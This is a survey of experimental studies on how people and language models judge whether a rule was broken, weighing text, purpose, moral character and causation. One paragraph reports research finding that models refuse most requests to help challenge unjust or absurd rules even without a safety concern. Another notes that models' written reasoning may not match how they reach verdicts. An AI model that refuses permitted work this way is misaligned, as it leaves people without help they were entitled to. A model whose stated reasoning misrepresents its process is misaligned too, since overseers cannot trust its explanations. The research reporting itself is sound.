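Arbel concludes that models are better at showing "what tends to matter" than how much it matters. He wants judges to use them to check their intuitions, with the kind of disclosure that he and Hoffman propose for questions about words. He considers models most useful when the legal question is what people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, and least suitable when the question is what people ought to do.

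Other legal scholars disagree about how much courts would gain. In *Majoritarian Signals*, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren think such tools could make judging more transparent, consistent and fair. Pruss and Allen call the promise of more empirical judging false. *Generative Misinterpretation*, which is about reading legal texts, adds that supporters haven't explained what would make a model's fluent answer a legitimate interpretation. A similar objection applies to reasonableness. Even a perfect survey would only show a judge what people think is reasonable, and Hand argued that common practice can be careless.

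Arbel compares changes because the models' absolute scores are unreliable, but a court often needs an absolute amount, such as how long the government may hold someone. In the survey by Patel and colleagues, half of the people put reasonable detention before deportation at 10 days or less, while half of the models' answers were 90 days or more. A judge who used a model to check her intuition that a 60-day detention was reasonable could easily be reassured, even though most people would probably think it far too long.

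## When a rule's wording and its purpose disagree

Someone can agree that Fuller's memorial truck is a vehicle and still deny that it breaks the no-vehicles rule. To measure how much a rule's text and its purpose each affect such verdicts, researchers write four versions of a story, in which a character violates the text, the purpose, both or neither. These are the versions for a restaurant that bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing its customers:

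| | Disturbs customers | Disturbs nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a dog | A noisy pet dog | A well-trained guide dog |
| Brings no dog | A squawking parrot | A quiet dinner |

People then say whether the customer broke the rule. Someone who goes only by the text will say yes for both dogs and no for the parrot. Someone who goes only by the purpose will say yes for the noisy dog and the parrot, and no for the guide dog. The two will give the same answers about the noisy dog and the quiet dinner.

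### New shoes and muddy feet

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested Hart's and Fuller's views in four experiments with volunteers, most of them Brazilian. They first asked 272 people about a restaurant's ban on dogs. Almost everyone (96%) said that a misbehaved dog broke the rule, and 7% said that a goldfish did. Participants split over a guide dog (48%) and a taxidermied dog (44%), probably for different reasons. When participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each "was a dog", the guide dog averaged 6.5 and the taxidermied one 5.0. They disagreed about whether the rule covered the guide dog, but at least some of them also disagreed about whether the taxidermied animal was a dog.

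Another result is harder to explain by text and purpose. People rated a quiet dog in a handbag about the same as the guide dog on whether it was a dog and whether it would bother customers, yet 90% said the handbag dog broke the rule. They may have considered that a blind customer needs his dog, or known that laws often exempt guide dogs. Either way, the guide dog case tests more than the restaurant's stated purpose for the rule.

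In the second experiment, 200 people judged cases under four rules, which banned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. The table shows the results across all four rules. Its examples come from the shoe rule, which was meant to keep the floor clean.

| Case | Said the rule was broken | Disagreement score d |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots (violates both) | 93% | 0.26 |
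| Brand-new shoes (violates only the text) | 62% | 0.94 |
| Muddy bare feet (violates only the purpose) | 22% | 0.69 |
| Clean bare feet (violates neither) | 4% | 0.15 |

The effects of text and purpose multiply if we convert the percentages to odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. In the researchers' statistical model, violating the text multiplied the odds by about 43, and violating the purpose multiplied them by about 7.7. The odds for clean bare feet are 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042. Multiplying by 43 gives 1.8, which is a 64% chance of a yes, and multiplying by 7.7 gives 0.32, or 24%. Multiplying by both gives about 14, or 93%. Purpose therefore has a larger effect in percentage points when the text alone leaves people close to evenly split. Dirtying the floor adds 31 points for someone in shoes but only 18 for someone barefoot.

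Struchiner and colleagues took Hart's view to predict that new shoes would count as a violation more often than muddy feet, and Fuller's to predict the reverse. The results favour Hart's view. The park rule was an exception, but there the case that violated only the text was a toy car, which most people don't think is a vehicle.

However, how much more people rely on a rule's text than on its purpose depends on what else they are asked. In the third experiment, 175 people judged 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictated a text message to his phone under a law against texting while driving. Separate groups rated whether he broke the law, whether he sent a text message and whether he was to blame. Across cases, ratings of whether the rule was broken correlated about equally with ratings of whether the act fit the rule's text (0.55) and whether the person was to blame (0.61). Only about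 ten people gave each rating of each case, so these correlations are imprecise.

The fourth experiment gave 364 people cases that clearly violated only a rule's text or only its purpose, and varied the questions they were asked. People who were not asked about blame rated both kinds of violation about the same on a seven-point scale (3.46 for text and 3.54 for purpose). People who also rated how blameworthy the character was gave text violations a higher rating (4.58) and purpose violations about the same rating (3.45).

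One explanation is that people's ordinary idea of breaking a rule includes both text and purpose, but a separate question about blame leads them to treat the rule question as being about the text. Another is that their idea is purely textual, but they say someone didn't break the rule when they have no other way to say he did nothing wrong. The experiment is compatible with both explanations, but it shows that adding a separate question about blame can make the public look more textualist.

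The results do not fully support either philosopher. Fuller's strongest claim, that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose, poorly describes the majority who said that harmless new shoes broke the rule. But 38% disagreed, even though the shoes were plainly shoes, so the clear text did not settle the case for everyone.

### Whether a purpose changes what a word covers

A yes-or-no question cannot show which of two violations is worse. Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, instead showed people pairs of possible vehicles. One group chose the better example of a vehicle, another the worse violation of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", and a third the bigger nuisance in a park. Many such choices yield a score for each object. A common formula for this is

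P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two objects' scores. If 73% of people chose a motorbike over a skateboard, for example, their scores would be one point apart.

The ranking of violations should match the ranking of vehicles if only the text mattered, and the ranking of nuisances if only the purpose mattered and that purpose was to prevent nuisance. Tanswell and colleagues found that both the meaning of the wording and the intention behind the rule influenced judgments of violation. Their method shows in more detail than a yes-or-no survey how objects compare, but a ranking has no cut-off, so the worse of two violations might still be something that most people would allow.

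A rule's purpose could change what people take "vehicle" to cover, or lead them to make an exception. In *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues gave 200 people twelve rules, such as a theatre's ban on electronic devices. Each rule came with one of three purposes or with none, and people picked the pictured objects that would violate it or, for some rules, satisfy it. People chose a torch, a borderline electronic device, most often when the ban's stated purpose was to prevent distracting light. They almost never chose a candle, whatever the purpose, though it also gives off light.

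Across the rules, a stated purpose had the largest effect on borderline members of a category, though it also affected some clear members. People chose a portable stereo more often when the theatre was worried about noise than when it was worried about light. The researchers conclude that a rule's purpose helps determine which things its words apply to. The result for the candle supports this conclusion, because it shows that people didn't simply ban whatever caused the problem. But people were choosing which items broke the rule rather than which were electronic devices, so some may have thought the stereo was a device that the rule didn't cover.

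These experiments state a rule's purpose or assume it is obvious, but the purpose of a real rule is often neither stated nor obvious. Almeida, Knobe and colleagues found in four studies that people infer a rule's purpose more from current practice than from its author's original intention or from moral value. If a park adopted its vehicle ban for safety but now enforces it mainly to keep the paths quiet, people may think the ban's purpose is quiet. Two people who both judge by purpose could then disagree about a silent electric car because one thinks the ban is for safety and the other thinks it is for quiet.

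### New stories for language models

In 2024, Almeida and other researchers found that language models' verdicts on rules correlated very highly with people's, although the models' answers varied less. But the stories used in the study were already on the internet, so the models might have repeated text from their training data. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested this possibility in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, using five experiments with 13 models.

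In the first experiment, Study 1A, the researchers took four published rules, about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. They wrote new stories to match the old ones, replacing the guide dog with a service dog and a naughty monkey with a squawking parrot. They tested 115 people and ran Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o 240 times each. Each person or run read all 16 stories in either the old or the new set and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character "broke the rule". The models couldn't have learned the new stories in training, because their latest training cut-off was May 2024 and the researchers finished collecting answers in January 2025.

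The researchers also tried to make the models' answers vary as much as people's. For each of the 16 original stories, they calculated the standard deviation of people's ratings. They then ran each model ten times at each of ten temperatures and chose the temperature T with the smallest error:

error(T) = mean over the 16 stories of (model's standard deviation at T − people's standard deviation)²

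The best temperatures were 0.4 for Claude 3, 0.9 for Gemini, 1.0 for Llama and 1.8 for GPT-4o. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so repeating the procedure might have produced somewhat different settings.

Both the rule's text and its purpose affected the verdicts of people and of every model. The table shows how many points a violation added to the rating.

| Effect | Original stories | New stories |
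|---|---|---|
| Text, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Text, range across the four models | 3.08–4.2 | 2.62–3.54 |
| Purpose, range across the four models | 1.7–2.56 | 2.43–3.19 |

The researchers had expected the two sets of stories to produce the same results, but the rule's text had a smaller effect in the new stories for people and for all four models. They take this as a sign that models pick up subtle differences between stories as people do. The agreement is some evidence for that, but the change for people was only 0.3 points and accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in their ratings (p = 0.036). The wording of the new stories may also explain the change. The rule in the original restaurant story was meant to stop pets disturbing customers, while the rule in the new one was meant to stop "noisy interruptions by unruly pets", which may have made the purpose more vivid.

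The temperature adjustment only partly worked. The average standard deviation was 1.16 for people but 0.59 for Claude 3 and 0.57 for GPT-4o. It was about 0.7 for Gemini and Llama, which did not differ significantly from people. Some models gave a particular story the same rating every time. Even a perfect match would not have reproduced the disagreement between people, because a higher temperature only makes one model's ratings vary more.

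### Different prompts, time limits and amounts of reasoning

Study 1B used four smaller and newer models: Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the questions, in four ways. They also reversed the scale for half the runs, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". These changes affected the ratings, but every model's ratings still depended on both the rule's text and its purpose. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was never below 0.775, and its median was 0.91.

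A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because the design includes many easy cases. A model that ignored purpose and answered yes to every text violation and no to everything else would correlate at 0.93 with the four percentages that Struchiner and colleagues found for shoes, vehicles, sleeping and phones. The separate effect of purpose is therefore better evidence that the models treat rules as people do.

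These prompt changes were milder than the nine wordings that Purushothama and colleagues used for insurance claims. Reversing the scale is a demanding test, but none of the changes added a "not" or a "disagree" to the sentence being judged. Nunes and colleagues also looked at averages, which can stay stable even when individual verdicts change.

In Studies 2A and 2B, the researchers told the models either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. People in an earlier experiment had relied more on the rule's wording when they had to wait. The instruction gave the models no extra time to think, since the procedure aimed to get a single-token answer either way. The researchers reasoned that a model that had memorised the human results would reproduce them, while one that had mastered the concept would ignore the instruction.

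The instruction to wait did not affect GPT-4o or Llama. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 changed partly as people did. When told to wait, they more often classified a violation of the text alone as breaking the rule (70% instead of 54% for Gemini, and 98% instead of 89% for Claude). But Claude also became more likely to classify a violation of the purpose alone as breaking the rule, whereas people became less likely to. The instruction affected all four smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people, while purpose had a larger effect on Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini when they were told to wait. The system prompt and scale changed these reactions much more than they changed the effects of text and purpose.

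The researchers treat the mixed results as evidence against memorisation, but the results are hard to interpret. In Study 1B, the system prompts told the models they were participants in a study. A model playing a participant with four seconds to answer might reasonably imitate a hurried person even if it understood rules well. A model could also ignore the time limit without understanding rules at all.

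Study 3 varied how much the models could reason by setting their "reasoning effort" to low, medium or high. It ran GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B 60 times each at each level. Three of the five showed no detectable change. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. For Sonnet 5, the effect of violating the text fell from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort. More effort therefore made Sonnet 5 less textualist, whereas waiting had made people more textualist.

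Nunes and colleagues conclude that most models apply rules fluently, without having to reason step by step. But a higher effort setting doesn't guarantee more reasoning. In a small follow-up, Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning in only 3 of its 24 high-effort responses. The reasoning the researchers sampled from several models tended to be about the rule's text and rarely mentioned its purpose, even when the character had violated only the purpose. Since purpose clearly affected the verdicts, the written reasoning may be a poor guide to how the models reached them.

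### Have the models mastered the concept of a rule?

Nunes and colleagues think that a model has mastered a concept if its answers change with relevant differences and stay much the same when irrelevant details change. Their results rule out some simple explanations of the models' answers. The models gave similar answers to stories written after their training, so they were not just reciting published answers. Their verdicts depended on the rule's purpose, so they were not just checking whether the story contained a dog. The effects also persisted when the scale was reversed, which means the models did not simply prefer high numbers for certain stories.

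However, the new stories closely copied the old ones, with the same four rules and the same pattern of cases, and legal writers have discussed bans on vehicles in parks for decades. A model could have learned that bans on dogs usually exempt service animals, and applied this to Louis and his service dog without working out the purpose of the restaurant's rule.

A harder test would keep the rule and the animals the same but change the purpose, much as Waldon and colleagues did with the theatre. Suppose the restaurant bans dogs because the cook is severely allergic to them. The guide dog then violates both the rule's text and its purpose, and the squawking parrot violates neither. A model that takes the rule's purpose into account should become more likely to classify the guide dog as a violation and less likely to classify the parrot as one. If it has only learned that guide dogs are allowed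 and noisy pets are not, its answers should barely change.

When a rule's text and purpose agree, a model that gets the case wrong has probably misunderstood something. But people disagree about cases where the two conflict, such as the guide dog, so a model can't show mastery by giving the right verdict on them. It can still show that it weighs the same considerations as people, which is what these experiments mostly measure.

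A model that recognises a reason against applying a rule does not necessarily act on it. For example, it might judge that a blind customer's guide dog doesn't break the restaurant's rule, but refuse to help him persuade the waiter to let him in. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise open to challenge. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests, including requests that raised no separate safety concern. They engaged with the reason that undermined the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still declined to help. Judging a violation is a different task from helping with one, and a cautious assistant might refuse because it can't check the user's story.

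## How moral judgment of a person affects whether they broke a rule

Suppose two customers ignore a restaurant's ban on dogs. One takes good care of her dog, while the other puts hers in an uncomfortable carrier just after the dog has had an operation. The ban has nothing to do with how people treat their dogs, so both customers should get the same verdict. But people are more likely to say that the cruel owner broke the rule.

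*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,473 participants, of whom 293 were law students in Ireland and the rest were online workers. Each story gave a written rule and its purpose, and participants said whether a character had broken the rule.

### Bad rules and bad people

Earlier experiments had used only rules with good purposes. Someone who says that a squawking parrot breaks the dog ban may be following the rule-maker's intention, or may disapprove of the noise. To separate these explanations, Flanagan and colleagues gave the same rule either a good purpose or a bad one. In one story, a king sets a speed limit of 30 km/h, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The table shows how strongly 127 law students agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the character had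 violated the rule.

| What the character violated | Good purpose | Bad purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text nor purpose | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Only the purpose | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Only the text | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Both | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Violating the rule's purpose raised the rating by about 2 points on average when the purpose was good, but by a statistically insignificant 0.35 points when it was bad. The students therefore gave little weight to an intention they disapproved of. They still took the rule's text into account, because violating it raised the rating by more than 2 points even when the purpose was bad.

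At the end, the students rated whether each character had done "a bad thing". These ratings statistically accounted for the difference in rule judgments between good and bad purposes, so the researchers concluded that moral disapproval caused it. The order of the questions slightly weakens this conclusion, since some students may have called an act bad because they had already decided that it broke a rule.

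The second experiment, also with law students, kept the rules' purposes good and varied the character's conduct in ways unrelated to the rule. When a character violated only the text, the average rating was 2.60 for characters who had done nothing else wrong and 4.37 for blameworthy ones, such as the owner with the carrier. Since 4 is neutral, this is a shift from disagreement to slight agreement. When a character violated only the purpose, for example by bringing in a misbehaving monkey, blameworthiness made little difference (3.14 and 3.49). Good behaviour seems to help people who violate a rule's wording much more than bad behaviour hurts people who comply with it.

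### Excuse validation

To avoid accusing someone, people may also say that she didn't break a rule. Turri and Blouw (2015) used the term "excuse validation" for denying that a blameless rule-breaker broke the rule. Suppose a driver's speedometer fails without warning and she exceeds the speed limit. A friend who knows how fast she was going might still say that she didn't break the limit, because "she broke it" sounds like blame. His answer would then be poor evidence of what he thinks counts as breaking a rule.

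Flanagan and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by asking 213 people about rule-breaking and blame separately. Participants could say that a character had violated the statute but did not deserve a reprimand. The researchers also specified that the fictional country's constitution placed no moral limits on its laws, so participants could not assume that an unfair result must be legally wrong.

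When a character had violated only the rule's text, blameworthiness still raised the rating, from 4.06 to 4.74. It had no significant effect in the other cases. The researchers say this rules out asking a single question as the source of their earlier result, but it only makes it unlikely that reluctance to blame is the whole explanation. Such reluctance may still be part of it, because the effect was less than half as large as in the second experiment, although the comparison is rough because the participants and rating scale were different. A partial role for reluctance to blame also fits Struchiner and colleagues' finding that a separate question about blame made people more willing to say that harmless violations of a rule's text broke the rule.

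### Four seconds to answer

In the fourth experiment, 359 people answered yes or no. One group had four seconds to answer. The other had to wait 15 seconds, with the story still on the screen, and briefly explain their answers in writing.

| What the character violated | Said yes within 4 seconds | Said yes after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text nor purpose | 7% | 6% |
| Only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
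| Only the text | 52% | 67% |
| Both | 94% | 96% |

Waiting made people rely more on the rule's text and reduced disagreement. The disagreement score d fell from 0.98 to 0.77 for cases that violated only the rule's purpose, and from 1.00 to 0.88 for cases that violated only its text.

The researchers think that people react morally first and rely more on the wording once they have time to think. If so, a police officer who must decide on the spot will apply a rule less literally than the court that later reviews the decision. However, the slower group could also reread the rule and had to justify their answers, and either could have drawn their attention to its wording. The experiment also varied only the rule's text and purpose, not how the person in the story otherwise behaved, so it doesn't show that a person's bad character affects judgments less when people have more time.

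The last two experiments varied what the character knew. In one scenario, Jill's school bans phones in class, and she texts her friends on a new smartwatch. The ban's purpose was either easy to guess (to make students pay attention) or hard to guess (to reduce envy of other people's accessories), and Jill either knew the purpose or didn't. When characters like Jill violated a rule's purpose but not its wording, knowing the purpose changed the average rating by less than 0.1 on a four-point scale. This counts against the idea that verdicts simply follow blame, because a student who knowingly defeats the purpose of a rule seems more blameworthy than one who does so by accident.

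Ratings depended on whether the rule's purpose was easy to guess. When it was, the average rating for people who violated only the text fell from about 3.3 to 2.6. The sixth experiment, with 1,204 people, found a similar effect even when participants had only four seconds. Flanagan and colleagues infer that people judge Jill by what she *should* have known. But the result may have little to do with Jill, because making the purpose easier for her to guess also makes it easier for the reader to guess, which helps the reader work out what the rule means.

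### Is this a bias?

Moral judgments of a person may bias a verdict that ought to depend on the rule. Or the ordinary concept of breaking a rule may have a moral element, in which case people who consider morality are using the concept correctly. The difference matters for jurors who acquit someone because they think his conduct was justified. Lawyers call this jury nullification and usually describe it as a refusal to apply the law. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that some of these jurors may be applying the law as they understand it.

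The results for purposes and for character probably need different explanations. People could openly defend how they treated the king's speed limit by arguing that nobody has a duty to help him amuse himself, so the effect of purpose looks like part of the concept of breaking a rule. It is much harder to defend the view that a woman broke a ban on dogs because she was unkind to hers. The effect of character looks more like a bias, perhaps together with some reluctance to accuse nice people.

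In the second experiment, each participant saw only one version, so nobody had to knowingly judge the two dog owners differently. Researchers could test this by showing both owners to the same person. If people who see both give them the same verdict, they presumably regard judging them differently as a mistake.

### A war crimes appeal

Judges are supposed to set aside their feelings about a defendant. Spamann and Klöhn tested 31 US federal judges with an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Half the judges read an earlier decision that supported upholding his conviction, and half read one that supported reversing it. The case materials described the defendant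 either as remorseful and later working for reconciliation, or as unrepentant and ridiculing the tribunal.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often the judges and the model upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and averages in the paper.

| Defendant and precedent | Judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for upholding | 40% | 100% |
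| Sympathetic, precedent for reversing | 83% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for upholding | 100% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for reversing | 88% | 72% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning that it follows only the law, while sympathy influenced the judges. Law students who had decided the same case were also formalists.

The evidence about the judges is weak because nearly all the effect of sympathy comes from the first row, which represents only about ten people. When precedent favoured reversal, judges treated the two defendants almost alike. They also upheld the sympathetic man's conviction *more* often when precedent favoured reversing it, which neither law nor sympathy can explain. Posner and Saran acknowledge this anomaly and suggest that the small sample may explain it. The label "formalist" also fits GPT-4o only loosely, since it upheld most convictions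 even when precedent supported reversing them.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but the defendant's character still had no significant effect. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 for every version. Told to reason like a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider moral and practical consequences as well as rules, it still gave realist arguments for upholding the conviction. Sympathy had an effect only when they asked the model to evaluate the trial court as a legal scholar. According to the paper, that effect was in the wrong direction, with the model agreeing more often with the sympathetic man's conviction.

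Newer models gave mixed results. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperature settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the details that made a defendant sympathetic because it read summaries of the longest documents. But those details were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it received in full.

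### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused a more ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas law limited damages for such harm to $250,000, and Nebraska law had no limit. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. In half the versions they sat in Wyoming, where a rule required them to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others they sat in South Dakota, where a standard told them to use the law of whichever state had "the most significant relationship" with the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

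GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party did not significantly affect the judges or the model, so this study did not replicate the contrast from the war crimes case.

The judges may still have departed from the law for moral reasons. Only 31% of them applied the limit on damages, although the law required it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran think many judges considered it unfair to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. That is a judgment about the outcome, and a judge could make it without liking the woman.

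The 52% figure also depends on what counts as an error. The gap between GPT-5 and the judges, averaged over the four versions set in each state, was about 23 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 55 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one correct answer, because it lets a judge consider several connections to each state. Some of the judges' supposed errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of a vague phrase.

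Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but other models followed the law less consistently. o4-mini scored 79% and Llama 4 Scout 50%, and both Llama models tended to avoid the limit on damages, as the judges had. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner says the models are formalist because they learn the "official story" of law. Judges give legal reasons in their opinions and leave out their other motives. None of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. A model trained on such explanations would learn how judges justify decisions, which may differ from how they reach them.

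He also treats the models' resemblance to law students as a weakness, asking his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument is weak because students can be right about a precedent. Law students also aren't always formalists. In the first two experiments by Flanagan and colleagues, the law students responded to moral considerations when they judged short stories without precedents or legal briefs.

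### Law or justice, as instructed

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions in cases where a legal rule conflicted with a just result. People balanced the two. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents influenced people but had little effect on the models. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

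Katz's research summary, *AI and the Law*, describes a similar difference over contracts. When the other party to a contract faced real hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared the loss. It treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Nunes and colleagues, who found that models' judgments depended on a rule's purpose as well as its text. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because all of these studies tested GPT-4o.

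Part of the explanation is probably that judges accept a law's purpose, but not sympathy, as a legal reason. They openly cite purpose in their opinions, so a model that had learned how judges officially justify decisions would be influenced by purpose but not by a defendant's remorse. The instructions also differed. Nunes and colleagues asked whether a character "broke the rule", which left open how much purpose should count, whereas an instruction to follow the law, or to do justice, specifies which consideration to prefer. People given the same instruction still let both considerations affect their judgments, so the models may simply follow instructions more closely on this task.

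It is also unclear whether models respond to a rule's purpose itself or to the harm done by violating it. The rules that Nunes and colleagues used all seem to have had decent purposes, so violating the purpose also caused harm. The story about the king could separate the two. If a model classifies a driver who keeps to 30 km/h but spoils the king's fun as breaking the rule, it is following the rule-maker's intention in a case where people mostly would not.

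Another useful test would be to ask models in some runs whether each of the two dog owners broke the rule, and in others to decide the case under the law. If models judged the cruel owner more harshly only on the first question, the instruction to apply the law would explain much of their apparent formalism. A model that treated the owners alike on both questions might apply the ban more fairly than people do, but it would predict a jury's decision poorly.

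## How breaking a norm changes who is judged to be the cause

A university receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own, and she has emailed several reminders. In practice, both groups take pens. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take one. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pen.

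Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, described a problem that arose after a professor and an assistant both took pens. The problem would not have occurred if either of them had left the pens alone, and people in both positions usually took pens. The main difference was that only the professor broke a rule. When participants rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

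Later experiments confirmed that the rule mattered. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a version in which faculty members were also allowed to take pens, and people were less inclined to call the professor the cause. In another version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors always did. People still tended to call the professor the cause. People with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what the people involved had caused.

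Lawyers usually test whether an act was a factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. Both pen-takers pass that test. To hold someone liable, courts also require a "proximate" cause, one connected closely enough to the harm. These results matter to courts because this second requirement makes them choose among many factual causes.

### Why the rule-breaker seems to be the cause

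The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe think that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that they most readily imagine something normal in place of something abnormal. "Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. People can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule and leaving the receptionist a pen, but they are less likely to imagine the assistant leaving a pen she was allowed to take.

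The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues think that people want to blame the professor and therefore exaggerate his part in causing the problem. On a third view, people are judging responsibility and exaggerate nothing. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose hold that the ordinary idea of causing something is close to that of being responsible for it, and Samland and Waldmann think that participants understand the question as one about responsibility. *Following the FAD* supports the responsibility view with variations on a simple scenario. People's answers did not fit three existing theories of causation, including two that take normality into account.

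Cases with a harmless outcome help separate these explanations. Suppose Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and her husband Bill gets the right half from a friend. Participants thought Sue was less of a cause of the couple owning the pair when Bill stole his half than when he bought it. People aren't blamed for owning bookends, so a wish to spare Sue from blame can't easily explain this result.

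### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues turned the first explanation into a formula. Let c be how normal the event in question is, from 0 to 1, and a how normal the other event is. They treat c as the chance that someone who is thinking about the case imagines the event happening. If she imagines it not happening, she checks whether it was necessary, meaning that the outcome would not have occurred without it. If she imagines it happening, she checks whether it was sufficient, meaning that it would still have produced the outcome if other things had been somewhat different. The strength of the cause is the average of the two checks, weighted by how often she makes each:

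strength = (1 − c) × necessity + c × sufficiency

When the outcome requires both events, each is fully necessary, so necessity is 1. The event is sufficient only if the other one also happens, so sufficiency is a:

strength = (1 − c) + c·a

When either event would do, neither is necessary, because the other happened anyway. Each is sufficient by itself, so the strength is simply c.

Suppose the professor's act has a normality of 0.2 and the assistant's 0.9. The receptionist's problem required both acts, so the professor's strength is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and the assistant's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If either act had been enough, the order would reverse:

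| | Outcome requires both acts | Either act is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaker (c = 0.2, a = 0.9) | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Rule-follower (c = 0.9, a = 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.90 |

The formula also applies to events that nobody could be blamed for. Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than some number. He gets heads and a 12. If he needed more than 2, a 35 in 36 chance, the coin's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 35/36, or about 0.99. If he needed more than 11, a 1 in 36 chance, it is about 0.51. People judged the coin to be less of a cause when the dice roll he needed was unlikely. When either the coin or the dice was enough to win, the odds on the dice made no difference to how people judged the coin, as the formula predicts.

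### When breaking the rule makes someone less of a cause

The reversal was a better test of the formula, because the researchers had designed it to fit such earlier findings. In one of their stories, a boss tells Suzy to arrive at exactly 9 a.m. Some participants read that the boss told Billy not to come in, and others read that Billy was supposed to be there. Suzy and Billy both arrive at 9, and a motion detector goes off. In some versions the detector needs two people to set it off, and in others one is enough. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 whether Billy had caused the detector to go off.

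The first experiment used four stories of this kind, and the second used four in which an event was merely unlikely. After exclusions for failed comprehension checks, 426 people remained in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

| Average agreement that the act or event was the cause | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: outcome requires both | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules: either is enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
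| Likelihood: outcome requires both | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Likelihood: either is enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal appeared in both experiments. The blame explanation does not easily account for it, because people who wanted to blame Billy for disobeying his boss should not have rated him as less of a cause. The responsibility view does not easily account for it either, unless disobeying somehow makes him less responsible. But the reversal was weaker than the original effect. Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating by about 1.1 standard deviations when the detector needed two people, and lowered it by about 0.5 when one was enough.

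Blame may still play a part. When the outcome required both acts, breaking a rule raised the causal rating least in the one story with a good outcome, in which someone steals from a friend and a car starts. Icard and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to credit bad people with good results, and accept that more than one process may be involved.

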